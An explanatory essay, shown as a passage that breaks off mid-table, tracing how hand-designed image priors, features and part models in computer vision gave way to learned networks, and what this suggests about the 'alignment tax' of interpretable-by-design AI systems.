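# Do structured, interpretable-by-design methods survive scaling? What the history of computer vision suggests for AI alignment

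## What counts as structure, and what would it mean for it to survive scaling?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images, such as which objects a photograph shows, how far away they are, or what a noisy picture looked like before the noise. From the 1960s until about 2012, most of its methods relied on assumptions that researchers wrote down by hand, such as how cameras project a scene or what ordinary pictures look like. Neural networks, which are programs that adjust many numerical weights until they fit a set of examples, then took over most of the field's tasks. Many of the older methods fell out of use, but some continued to be used inside the networks.

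Why that happened matters to people who work on the safety of advanced AI, because several of their proposals call for systems in something like the older style, with parts that people can state, read and check. If every design of that sort falls behind as computing power grows, the proposed systems probably will too. If only some do, someone has to work out which. People can easily misunderstand each other on this subject because "structured", "interpretable" and "survive" each have several meanings.

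### End-to-end learning and scaling

A classical vision program was a pipeline. One stage might find edges, another might group them into outlines, and the last might compare the outlines with stored shapes. Engineers designed every stage and could say what each one produced.

End-to-end learning does away with the hand-specified stages and trains one network from raw input to final output. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) describes it as gradient-based learning applied to the system as a whole. Every part has to be differentiable, meaning a program can compute how a tiny change in any weight would change the output. Training repeatedly measures the error at the output, computes how each weight contributes to it, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.

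Explicit structure means the parts of a system that people wrote down: a formula, a rule, a geometric model, a set of named variables. End-to-end networks still have some, since somebody chose the layers and their connections. But Glasmachers points out that a designer may intend one module for vision and another for memory, and nothing in the training makes either module perform its intended role, because training only reduces the final error.

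Glasmachers also thought that this would become a practical obstacle. In one experiment, each module had to pass one of ten symbols through a bottleneck of four units and reproduce it at the other end. A single module learned this easily. Each module added to the chain multiplied the training effort by about ten, and with five modules, eight of ten runs had still not succeeded after a billion gradient computations. The forecast about size has not held up, since engineers now routinely train networks with many billions of weights by gradient descent, but the remark about roles has held up better.

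Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* defines scaling as making models larger and training them on more data with more compute. A method that looks good at one scale can look poor at another, so a comparison between a structured method and a learned one should include its date and the scale at which the methods were compared.

### Four kinds of structure

The oldest kind is an assumption about the statistics of the world. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so a program can score a candidate image x by adding up the squared differences between neighbours:

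R(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

The formula gives smooth images a low score and random speckle a high one. A formula like this is a prior, an assumption about what the answer is likely to look like, made before seeing the data. This assumption is false at the edges of objects, where brightness jumps and the formula penalises the right answer. A mismatch between a model's assumptions and the world is called misspecification, and more data cannot remove it.

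Knowledge of the measurement process is more reliable than an assumption like "images are smooth", because engineers can calibrate the former against the actual device but not the latter. A medical scanner turns a body into a list of numbers by physics that its makers understand, and a camera turns a scene into a picture by geometry. In the simplest camera model, a point at sideways distance X and depth Z lands on the sensor at position fX/Z, where f is the focal length, so doubling the depth halves the offset. This known route from scene to measurement is called the forward model.

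The two often appear in one formula. Given a measurement y and a forward model A, a program can look for the image x that minimises

‖A(x) − y‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures how well the image fits the scanner data, the second measures how plausible the image looks, and λ sets the balance between them. Someone could keep A and train a network to learn R from examples, which would make the system a hybrid of explicit structure and learned parts.

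Architectural constraints limit what a network can compute, or can easily learn, without describing any particular image. In convolution, a network applies the same small grid of weights at every position, so a detector it learns in one corner works everywhere. Connecting every pixel of a 100 by 100 image to each of 10,000 outputs takes 100 million weights, while a single 3 by 3 filter takes nine. Sparsity, which requires most weights or signals to be zero, is another architectural constraint. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) treats convolution as innate knowledge and quotes its best-known advocate, Yann LeCun, who concluded in 1989 that networks generalised better the more knowledge their designers built in.

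The fourth kind of structure, human-readable intermediate variables, is the only one that exists mainly to help people understand the model. For example, a bird classifier might have to estimate wing colour and beak shape first, then name the species from those estimates alone. A layer of human-named concepts that the prediction must pass through is called a concept bottleneck.

### Structure and readability are different properties

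A network can be structured without being readable. The rule of convolution fits on half a page, but it gives almost no clue to what a network with millions of convolutional weights has learned to respond to. Readable features can also appear without being designed in. When Glasmachers trained a small network on handwritten digits, the filters in its first layer developed clearly recognisable orientations.

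Transparency also depends on size. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that deep decision trees and unwieldy lists of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network, even though every branch and rule is visible. The paper distinguishes three meanings of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance a proof that it always arrives at the same solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) classifies models similarly and limits the depth of its decision trees so that they stay simulatable.

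Even in a decomposable model, a weight can be easy to read and still easy to misinterpret. Lipton notes that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age or weak immunity.

A model is interpretable by design if people built it so that they can read what its internal variables or steps mean. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, asks that the model's form be limited so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. Rudin's main example is a set of three if-then rules that predicts re-arrest from age and number of past crimes. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score that is widely used in American courts and takes more than 130 factors as input. An algorithm found the three rules in data, so a readable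 model doesn't have to be written by hand.

Post-hoc interpretability covers methods that try to explain a network after ordinary training. Rudin distrusts them, arguing that a perfectly faithful explanation would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. One of Rudin's examples is a saliency map, which shows the pixels that influenced a decision. For a photograph of a dog, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Madsen and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, are more sympathetic, because post-hoc methods adapt to many more models and could matter more if their explanations were accurate. They also repeat a warning from Jacovi and Goldberg that applies to Rudin's side, that claims of inherent interpretability have to be verified.

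Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. The evidence for this is good when the data already come as meaningful columns, such as age or debt, but individual pixels don't have that kind of meaning. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in vision, and claims only that some forms of interpretability can be built into vision models without losing accuracy.

A case that Lipton takes from Caruana and colleagues shows why readability is useful. A model for predicting death from pneumonia had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that lowered their risk. A person reading the model could spot this problem, which testing its accuracy on the same records would never have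 exposed.

### Four senses of survival

A method may survive by scoring best on benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare systems. It may score lower but stay in use, perhaps because it runs on a cheap chip or because nobody has enough images to train a replacement. It may become a component, as a camera model can within a system that learns everything else. Or it may stop producing answers and remain only as a tool for analysis. Glasmachers briefly used oriented filters this way, as a sign that a digit network had learned something. In the networks that failed, the filters had barely changed from their starting values.

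Evidence that a method survives in one sense is poor evidence that it survives in another. Leaderboards don't show which methods factories use, and a formula built into a network may contribute very little to its output.

### Sutton's argument

The best-known statement of the case against built-in knowledge is a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial, error and reward. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, holds that general methods which exploit growing computation win in the long run, and by a large margin. The argument has four steps, all of them claims about history:

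1. AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their systems.
2. Doing so always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

The cause is the falling price of computation. Researchers plan as if their computing budget were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve performance. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, the available computation grows massively. Sutton's examples are chess, where massive search beat Kasparov in 1997, then Go some twenty years later, speech recognition, and vision. In his one paragraph on vision, Sutton writes that early methods looked for edges, generalized cylinders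 (solid shapes swept out along an axis), or SIFT features (hand-designed descriptions of small image patches), "But today all this is discarded."

Sutton supports his claim by noting that modern networks perform much better, which answers the benchmark question. But "discarded" is a claim about use, and he gives no evidence about use. His answer on components is mixed, because his next sentence says the networks do rely on convolution and certain invariances. He later lists symmetries among the things designers should not build in, yet convolution builds in the symmetry that an object stays the same object when it moves across the picture. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) recounts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's reply that people had designed convolution for exactly this purpose.

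The lesson can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, all built-in knowledge is wasted effort, and the essay's phrase about the "colossal waste" of researchers' time gives this some support. On the weak reading, human knowledge loses where computation can substitute for it. Sutton writes that relying on human knowledge and relying on computation need not conflict, though in practice they tend to, and his later remarks also lean towards the weak reading. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel suggests that hand-tuning by researchers works but scales much worse than compute, and Sutton answers "Yep." Sutton also calls the lesson an empirical observation about seventy years that need not hold for the next seventy. But the weak reading should not reassure anyone who plans to start from human knowledge and scale up afterwards, since Sutton tells Patel that this need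 not go badly but in practice always has.

In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) similarly distinguishes a "soft" reading of the lesson from a "hard" one, "scale is all you need", and asks whose knowledge the lesson concerns. Sutton argues against building researchers' knowledge into the design. Language models also depend on the knowledge that millions of people put into the training text, and Rogers argues that scaling has deepened that dependence. A vision network trained on photographs with human labels also depends on human knowledge in its training data.

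The weak reading is more useful because it makes different predictions for different kinds of structure. Hand-written image statistics should be replaced first, since a large set of photographs contains them in more detail than a formula can. A scanner's physics should last longer, because it is easy to write in and a network that learned it from data would at best recover what engineers already knew. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't favor named variables, so more computation doesn't supply a substitute for them. It may only make them seem less worthwhile to keep.

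### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment, in its most common technical sense, is the problem of making an AI system try to do what people intend. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) calls this intent alignment. The word also has wider uses, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that they conflict. Researchers who worry about harm from incompetent systems want more capable ones, while those who worry about AI seizing control may object to a proposal because it adds capability. An interpretable system that is somewhat less capable than its rivals would disappoint the first group but might be acceptable to the second.

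However, it is acceptable only if people use it. An alignment tax is the extra cost, or lost capability, of an aligned system compared with the best unaligned alternative. Wiktionary traces the term to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. LessWrong's page on the term describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, while a tax that takes all of the system's performance leaves a choice between an unaligned system and none.

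Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the cost of alignment into lost performance, the effort and expense of development, and the delay before deployment. A concept bottleneck could incur all three, since its predictions may be worse and its concept labels take money and time to collect. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly distinguishes whether a design is too hard to build from whether other AI systems would easily outcompete it once built. Benchmark results in vision are mostly evidence about the second question.

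The size of the tax that developers would tolerate is disputed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competitors in a race rationally push it as low as they can, and cites laboratories that shut down their safety teams. These closures are weak evidence that developers deliberately minimize the tax, since companies close teams for many reasons. The tax can also be negative. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) uses the term "alignment subsidy" for alignment work that makes a system perform better, and cites earlier alignment methods as precedents.

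According to LessWrong, Christiano's two responses to the alignment tax are to find the will to accept it or to reduce it. The history of computer vision is mainly evidence about the size of the tax for proposals such as transparent world models, which predict what an action would cause and whose parts people can read and check. It is weaker evidence about whether people would accept the tax, because a researcher choosing between two programs for recognising cats usually had little reason to give up accuracy for the one that people could read.

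## How did explicit image priors work, and how much could people read from them?

Much of classical computer vision was restoration, the recovery of a clean image from a noisy, blurred or incomplete measurement. The whole problem fits on one line:

y = Ax + n

Here x is the unknown image (a list of pixel values), y is the measurement, A is the forward model, and n is random noise. For a blurred photograph, A averages each pixel with its neighbours. For a scratched one, A deletes the pixels under the scratch. For one that is only noisy, A leaves the image unchanged.

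### From noise to a penalty

The measurement y is not enough to determine the true image x. *Image Denoising* (Elad, Kawar and Vaksman, 2023) shows this for the case where noise is the only corruption. If the noise follows a bell curve of width σ, the probability of measuring y when the true image is x is proportional to exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²). The image that makes the measurement most probable is therefore y itself, noise included. To do better, a program must also assume that speckled images are unlikely.

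Bayes' rule provides a way to use one. The probability of an image given the measurement is proportional to the probability of the measurement given the image, times the prior probability p(x) of the image. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the most probable image is the one that minimises

‖Ax − y‖²/2σ² − log p(x)

Now let p(x) be proportional to exp(−κR(x)), where R is a penalty on implausible images and κ sets its strength. Multiplying through by 2σ² gives the formula from the previous section, ‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x), with λ = 2σ²κ. The prior should therefore count more when the measurement is noisier. In practice, λ was also tuned to compensate for errors in the prior. In *Fields of Experts*, Roth and Black (2008) used example images to search for the best weight at each noise level. They note that this tuning would be unnecessary if the prior and the noise model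 were very accurate and the program could find the true minimum.

Elad and colleagues list a dozen ideas for choosing R, dating from about 1970 to 2017, and ask "can we really expect a simple formula to grasp the richness" of images.

### Penalties on neighbouring pixels

The oldest of these is the smoothness formula from the previous section, usually called the squared-gradient penalty. It was appealing partly because finding the minimum only takes solving a set of linear equations. But it typically blurs sharp edges into ramps, because a gradual change in brightness has a lower penalty than a sudden one. Suppose brightness rises from 0 to 10 along a row of pixels. If it rises in one jump, the penalty is 10² = 100. If it rises in ten steps of 1, the penalty is 10 × 1² = 10.

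Markov random fields gave researchers more freedom. In these models each pixel depends directly only on its neighbours, and the probability of an image is

p(x) = (1/Z) exp(−Σ U(xᵢ, xⱼ))

where U is the cost of a pair of neighbouring values and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Stuart and Donald Geman showed in 1984 that such models could restore images. Squared gradients are the special case U = (xᵢ − xⱼ)². A popular alternative lets the cost grow as the square up to some limit and then holds it constant, so that a very large jump costs no more than a fairly large one. The assumption is then that images consist of smooth regions with sharp boundaries.

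When these models fail, they typically lose texture. Roth and Black show a denoised photograph with crisp boundaries and unnaturally smooth surfaces between them. For some years it was unclear whether the fault lay in the models or in the programs that minimised their objective functions, because a program can easily settle on a poor solution with functions of this kind. In 2006 Yanover and colleagues computed exact minima for stereo vision, which estimates depth from two views. The results were still not high quality, which suggested that the models were misspecified.

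Leonid Rudin, Stanley Osher and Emad Fatemi proposed total variation in 1992. It adds up the sizes of the brightness changes without squaring them:

R(x) = Σ √(dₕ² + dᵥ²)

where dₕ and dᵥ are the horizontal and vertical differences at each pixel. The assumption is that images consist of flat patches with sharp edges between them. Along a single row, the formula reduces to the sum of absolute differences. The rise from 0 to 10 then costs 10 in one jump and also 10 in ten steps of 1. Total variation is thus indifferent between an edge and a ramp, as long as the brightness only goes up. It still penalises noisy wiggles: one pixel that sticks out by 1 from a flat region adds 2 to the total.

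A two-pixel example shows how the penalties interact with the data. Suppose a camera measures 0 and 10, with λ set to 1. The best restoration using squared differences is 3.3 and 6.7, which removes two thirds of the edge. Using total variation, it is 0.5 and 9.5. If the camera instead measures 0 and 1, the difference could easily be noise. Total variation removes it entirely, giving 0.5 and 0.5, while squared differences leave a third of it.

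Total variation fails on gentle slopes in brightness, such as those across a cheek or an evening sky, turning them into a series of flat steps. Noise on a slope creates small dips, and the smallest change that removes a dip is to flatten it into a plateau. A staircase has no higher a penalty than a smooth slope of the same height, so nothing in the penalty restores the slope.

### Dictionaries and repeated patches

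Sparse coding drops the focus on neighbouring pixels. Bruno Olshausen and David Field, whose papers of the 1990s made the idea well known, modelled each small patch of an image as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary. Training looks for a dictionary D and coefficients a that minimise

Σ ‖x − Da‖² + λ Σ S(a)

over many patches x, where S penalises coefficients that are not zero. The dictionary usually contains more patterns than a patch has pixels, but each patch may use only a handful. Trained on photographs, the method finds patterns that look like short edges at various angles, which people can recognise at a glance. (Researchers later applied the same method to the internal signals of neural networks.)

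K-SVD, a widely used training algorithm, alternates between picking a few patterns for each patch while the dictionary is fixed and updating the patterns one by one together with their coefficients. The method assumes that real structure needs few patterns while noise needs many, so it tends to lose fine detail that the dictionary describes badly. Patch models also don't directly represent how neighbouring patches fit together, and Roth and Black think this limited the models' use in vision.

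Other methods rely on repetition within the image itself. A brick wall contains many nearly identical bricks, and averaging them cancels the noise without blurring the mortar. Non-local means replaces each pixel by a weighted average of other pixels, with weights

w(i, j) = exp(−‖Pᵢ − Pⱼ‖²/h²)

where Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the patches around the two pixels and h controls how closely they must match. BM3D combines this idea with sparsity. It stacks similar patches into a block, applies a transform that concentrates their shared content in a few large numbers, sets the small numbers to zero and transforms back. Tekalp (2026), in *Image Modeling*, calls it the "gold standard" of denoising for over a decade.

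Both methods rely on repeated structure, so they help little where a detail occurs only once. Searching more widely for matches can also worsen the result, because noise makes some unrelated patches look alike.

These denoisers were more accurate than earlier ones but less explicit. Tekalp recounts Reehorst and Schniter's result that, because the matching weights change with the image, the corrections that non-local means and BM3D make are not, in general, downhill steps on any penalty R(x). An engineer can explain every stage of BM3D but has no formula that scores how plausible an image is. By the late 2000s, some of the best hand-designed methods were already procedures more than stated assumptions.

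### Features, parts and springs

Recognition needed a different kind of structure. A program that detects cars has to ignore most of what changes between photographs of cars, including lighting, colour and small shifts in position. Researchers therefore wrote features, which are fixed rules for turning pixels into numbers that these changes hardly affect.

SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999, describes distinctive points in an image. It blurs the image by several amounts and looks for points that stand out from their surroundings at some level of blur. It then places a 4 × 4 grid over each point, turned to match the main direction of the local edges, which cancels rotation. In each cell, it adds up how strongly brightness changes in each of eight directions. The resulting 128 numbers stay similar when the camera turns or moves closer, so a program can match the same corner of a building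 across two photographs.

In 2005, Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs applied similar counting to whole objects with histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). The program divides a window into cells, typically of 8 × 8 pixels, and records the strength of the edges in each of nine directions within each cell. It rescales the counts against neighbouring cells to cancel out overall lighting. A simple classifier then multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds the results. The weights act as a template of where edges should be and which way they should run.

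A rigid template copes badly with a horse that lifts its leg. The deformable part model, which Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues developed in the late 2000s, adds smaller templates for parts and attaches each to the whole by an imaginary spring:

score = match of whole + Σ (match of part − spring cost)

The spring penalty grows roughly with the square of the distance between a part and its usual place. For every candidate position of the object, the program places each part where its match score minus the spring penalty is highest. A person can draw the whole model as a set of templates in their usual positions. However, the training data only marked a box around each object, so the algorithm chose the parts. Some resemble wheels or heads, but the training did not require parts to be recognizable.

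### Readable formulas with unexpected consequences

The squared-gradient prior is a good example of explicitness helping people understand a method. Weiss and Freeman point out in *What makes a good model of natural images?* that this prior amounts to assuming that images have a bell-curve distribution. A histogram of brightness differences from one photograph is enough to refute this. Most differences are close to zero, and a few, at edges, are far larger than a bell curve would allow. Histograms from a wide range of natural scenes have the same shape. Researchers could see what was wrong with the assumption, and they switched to priors that penalized large differences less.

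Explicit formulas also permit proofs. In *Bilevel approaches for learning of variational imaging models*, Calatroni, Cao and colleagues (2015) write that hand-built models offer guarantees about error and stability but are limited in adapting to real data, while learned models fit the data well but give little insight into structure. They present a theorem showing that, as one would expect, the best weight on the penalty in total variation denoising is above zero if the noisy image has a higher total variation than the clean one.

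Even when a prior's formula is easy to read, its consequences are harder to see. One way to find them is to draw random images from the prior, which shows what kind of image it treats as typical. Samples from the classical priors are easy to tell from photographs, and Schmidt, Gao and Roth, in *A Generative Perspective on MRFs in Low-Level Vision*, measured how much their statistics differ. They drew 3,000 samples from each of several Markov random fields and compared the differences between neighbouring pixels with those in real photographs. On a scale where zero means identical distributions, two common pair costs scored 1.57 and 1.37, and a more flexible cost that they learned from data scored 0.006.

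Researchers had fitted the cost function of one of the poor performers directly to the histogram of pixel differences in real photographs, but the model produced a different histogram, with far too many differences near zero. Its users could see every symbol in the formula and still misjudged what it implied, because each pixel belongs to several pairs, so the costs interact and the shape of one term does not determine how the whole model behaves.

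The error was easy to miss because the priors worked. Schmidt and colleagues found that when programs searched for the single most probable image, how well a prior matched the statistics of images correlated only modestly with how well it removed noise, so good denoising was weak evidence that the prior's assumption was true. The correlation was high when they averaged over plausible images instead.

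Another way to read a prior is to look at what it does to texture. Bigdeli, Jin and colleagues (2017) visualised several popular priors in *Deep Mean-Shift Priors for Image Restoration* and found that most simplified texture to straight lines and sharp edges. Their own prior, built from a neural network, preserved more complicated curves.

### Learned filters that nobody could name

Fields of Experts, which Roth and Black first published in 2005, kept the Markov random field but used training to determine what to penalise. Their main model applies 24 filters, each a 5 × 5 grid of weights, at every position in the image, instead of comparing two neighbouring pixels. If a filter gives the response r, the penalty rises by α log(1 + r²/2), where α is a learned weight for that filter. The logarithm grows slowly, so an occasional strong response adds relatively little to the penalty. Training adjusts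 the filters and weights to lower the penalty on photographs relative to images the model generates. It took about 24 hours of processor time.

The learned filters worked better than simple differences. Roth and Black report the quality of one very noisy test image in decibels, where halving the error adds about six. The noisy image started at 20.29. A standard method that uses only differences between neighbouring pixels raised it to 27.18, non-local means to 28.21, Fields of Experts to 28.72, and a specialised denoiser to 28.90.

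The model is still one explicit formula, and all 24 filters fit on a page. But Roth and Black found that the filters seemed to lack the clearly interpretable, edge-like structure of filters trained on separate patches. They suspected the overlap between patches was the cause, since each filter has to account for structure that its neighbours also cover.

Weiss and Freeman concluded that the strange filters capture real properties of images and are not just a product of imperfect training. They tested this with a faster method that avoids the approximations Roth and Black had used. Their explanation is that a good filter for this purpose responds weakly to photographs and strongly to almost everything else. People have few names for patterns that photographs lack, so these filters are harder to describe than filters for patterns that photographs contain, such as edges and corners.

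Gao and Roth (2012), in *How well do filter-based MRFs model natural images?*, report that starting training from familiar edge-like filters worked worse than starting from random values, because training then got stuck in poor solutions. Their improved training procedure did produce filters that looked more structured than those of 2005. The resulting model also matched image statistics much better and denoised about as well as BM3D. Some of the strangeness of the 2005 filters may therefore have come from training, although a filter can look structured without being one that someone can name.

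### What HOG features hid from their designers

HOG is a harder test for the claim that explicit methods are readable, because people wrote every step of it. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) begins with a deformable part model that confidently detected a car in a patch of sea. People usually inspected HOG with a glyph, a diagram whose small strokes show the edge directions in each cell, but this gave little help with such errors.

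Their alternative, nicknamed HOGgles, turns HOG features back into pictures. The program learns two dictionaries from millions of patches, one for images and one for the matching HOG features, so that the same coefficients reconstruct a patch in both. Given HOG features, it finds a weighted sum of a few HOG dictionary entries that reproduces them, then adds up the corresponding image entries with the same weights. A car is visible in the picture recovered from the sea patch.

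Vondrick and colleagues tested which display people could read by asking online workers to sort 2,000 windows containing objects into 20 categories. The workers had first passed a training course and a qualifying test. Guessing would give 5% correct. Workers scored 19% with the standard glyphs and 38% with the recovered pictures. Doctoral students in computer vision at MIT scored 23% with the glyphs and never recognised a sheep or a sofa. Experts in HOG could therefore read less from its standard glyphs than non-experts could read from pictures made by a learned, post-hoc tool.

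A recovered picture fits the HOG features, but some of its content comes from the dictionary, so it needs to be interpreted with some caution. When the team trained the program on colour images, it often coloured grass and sky correctly, although HOG does not explicitly record colour. The dictionary had supplied the colours that usually go with such edges.

With that caveat, the pictures explain many of the detector's mistakes. The researchers recovered images from its most confident false alarms for people, chairs and cars, and nearly all looked like real people, chairs or cars. The original photographs included buses that the detector had labelled as chairs and cherries it had labelled as people. The classifier's decisions were therefore reasonable given its inputs. Lighting also caused trouble. In a photograph of a man in a dark room, HOG amplified the faint edges behind him until the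 wall and furniture became clearly visible.

Finally, the team had people do the detector's task. For each of several categories, they collected about 5,000 windows that the deformable part model had rated highly, about a fifth of them correctly, and had 25 people judge the HOG picture of each window. The participants tied with the model on cars and did slightly better on chairs and slightly worse on people, while cats seemed to leave the most room for improvement. When participants saw the original photographs of the chair windows instead, their accuracy was nearly perfect.

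The test may understate what HOG preserves, because recovering the pictures also loses some fine detail. But the gap for chairs was large, and Vondrick and colleagues concluded that the part model was already performing nearly as well as its features allowed. A better learning algorithm or a larger dataset would probably not have removed those false alarms. The researchers expected progress to come from richer features, which neural networks were by then learning from data.

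## Why did learned networks replace them?

Between 2012 and 2016, neural networks overtook hand-designed methods on one shared test after another. One of the first upsets came in denoising. Elad and colleagues, who worked on the problem, recall suspecting that "Denoising is Dead", meaning that the best programs had almost reached the limit of what anyone could recover from a noisy image.

### Plain networks against BM3D

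Burger, Schuler and Harmeling (2012), in *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 1*, tried to learn denoising purely from examples. They used a multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of neural network, which multiplies its input by a table of weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result, and repeats these steps several times. It has no convolution, no search for similar patches and no formula for what photographs look like. Their main network had about 28 million weights and turned a noisy patch of 39 × 39 pixels into a cleaner patch of 17 × 17. They then averaged the overlapping cleaned patches to restore the whole image.

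Training examples are easy to make, because adding noise to a clean patch produces a new one. The team took patches from about 1.8 million photographs and adjusted the network's weights about 350 million times, then tested it on 2,500 other images. At a medium noise level, it did better than BM3D on 92% of them, by an average of 0.29 decibels, or about 3% less error. It did better on 98% with very heavy noise and on 75% with light noise, though with light noise the average gain was only 0.1 decibels.

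BM3D still did clearly better than the network on pictures with regular patterns, which suit its patch matching. In a standard test photograph called "Barbara", where patterns cover a woman's trousers and a tablecloth, BM3D scored 30.67 decibels and the network scored 29.52. The network did better on hair and other irregular textures, but its quality fell quickly at noise levels it had not been trained on.

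The result cast doubt on the calculations behind the pessimism. Chatterjee and Milanfar had assumed that every patch belongs to one of a limited number of clusters, and used this to estimate how well any denoiser could do. Their limit was very close to BM3D's score on two test photographs, but the network exceeded that limit by about 0.4 decibels on one and 0.3 on the other. Burger and colleagues suspected that the cluster assumption was wrong. Levin and Nadler had calculated a different limit, which depended on patch size. They found that no method using 12 × 12 patches could beat BM3D by more than 0.07 decibels on one very noisy picture. The network beat it by 0.34, which is consistent with their calculation because the network used larger patches. In both cases, people had mistaken the limit of one family of methods for a limit on all denoising.

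Four years later, *Beyond a Gaussian Denoiser* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2016) roughly doubled the lead. Its network, DnCNN, has 17 convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters. It estimates the noise, which the program then subtracts from the picture. On 68 photographs, DnCNN beat BM3D by about 0.6 decibels at each of three noise levels. At the medium level, DnCNN scored 29.23 and BM3D 28.57, which means DnCNN's error was about 7% lower. A single version for a range of noise levels did nearly as well, which removed the earlier inflexibility. Methods that match patches still did better on "Barbara".

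Hand-designed methods weren't reliably faster, either. On an ordinary processor, the learned network DnCNN took 3.4 seconds to denoise a 512 × 512 pixel image, and the hand-designed BM3D took 2.9 seconds. WNNM, a more accurate patch-matching method than BM3D, took almost 13 minutes. On a graphics processor, DnCNN took about 0.05 seconds.

A third method in the same comparison, TNRD, helps show where the gain came from. It kept the mathematical form of Fields of Experts, the learned prior with 24 filters, but its designers trained the filters and penalty curves directly to remove noise. TNRD scored 28.92 at the medium noise level, about halfway between BM3D and DnCNN, so roughly half of the improvement did not require giving up an explicit form. Zhang and colleagues think the form of its prior limited TNRD, which is plausible, but DnCNN also had more layers and newer training techniques. Their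 network could not match TNRD without one of these techniques, batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers.

### Recognition on ImageNet and PASCAL VOC

The gap was much larger in recognition. The ImageNet challenge gave every team the same set of roughly 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each test picture and made an error only if all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, reports winning errors of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, both from pipelines built on hand-designed features. In 2012 the best such pipeline reached 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. AlexNet, a convolutional network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had trained on raw colour values, reached 16.4% that year.

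The 2012 contest also asked programs to draw a box around the object. Two of the leading feature-based teams used deformable part models for this. The AlexNet team trained a regression model to predict the box, which the organisers considered a weaker detection method. The AlexNet team's error was 34.2%, compared with 50.0% for the best rival.

The vast majority of teams used deep convolutional networks the next year. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning entry's error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human. The classification contest then ended because there was little room left for improvement.

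These results show that learned networks beat the earlier systems overall. But AlexNet differed from its rivals in its features, classifier, size and hardware, so the contest results don't show how much each difference contributed. Researchers at the 2012 workshop also disputed whether success at naming the main object in a picture would carry over to finding several objects in a cluttered scene.

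Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, took up that dispute with a system called R-CNN. They tested it on PASCAL VOC, a detection benchmark with 20 categories on which progress had been slow since 2010. The system works in four steps:

1. A hand-designed program proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object.
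2. The system stretches or squeezes each region to a fixed size.
3. A convolutional network turns the region into 4,096 numbers.
4. A simple linear classifier for each category scores those numbers.

The usual score on this benchmark, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding more of the objects with fewer false alarms. On the 2010 version of the test, deformable part models scored 33.4 and R-CNN scored 53.7. An earlier system that scored 35.1 is a closer comparison, because it used the same program as R-CNN to propose regions but described them with SIFT-type features. R-CNN scored 50.2 before a final step that adjusts the boxes, so most of its advantage over the earlier system came from what it did with the regions, even though its classifier was simpler. An analysis of R-CNN's false alarms fits this explanation. Compared with part models, far more of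 its errors were badly placed boxes, and fewer were confusions with the background.

PASCAL VOC had too few labelled objects to train such a network from scratch, so the team first trained it on ImageNet photographs, then continued training on PASCAL VOC. On the 2007 version of the test, the second stage raised the score from 44.7 to 54.2. Even without that stage, the network's features outscored the part model, which reached 33.7. Hand-designed features had no comparable way to benefit from a million labelled pictures of other things.

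### A part model rewritten as a network

Researchers usually thought of deformable part models and convolutional networks as different kinds of things, one an explicit model of objects and the other a black box. Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014), in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that anyone can convert the first into the second exactly. Matching a template at every position is already a convolution. The springs take slightly more work. If f(q) is how well a part matches at position q, the best score for a part whose usual place is p is

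max over q of [f(q) − d(p − q)]

where d is the spring penalty. Ordinary networks contain a step called max pooling, which keeps the largest response within a small window. That is the same formula with d equal to zero inside the window and infinite outside it, so the springs are a more general version of a standard layer. Another convolution adds the part scores together at the right offsets. A last step takes the maximum over several versions of the model, such as the front and side views of a car.

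The team then replaced HOG with features from a network trained on ImageNet and kept the templates and springs. This let them measure what the explicit parts contributed. The scores are for PASCAL VOC 2007:

| Features | Without parts | With eight parts |
|---|---|---|
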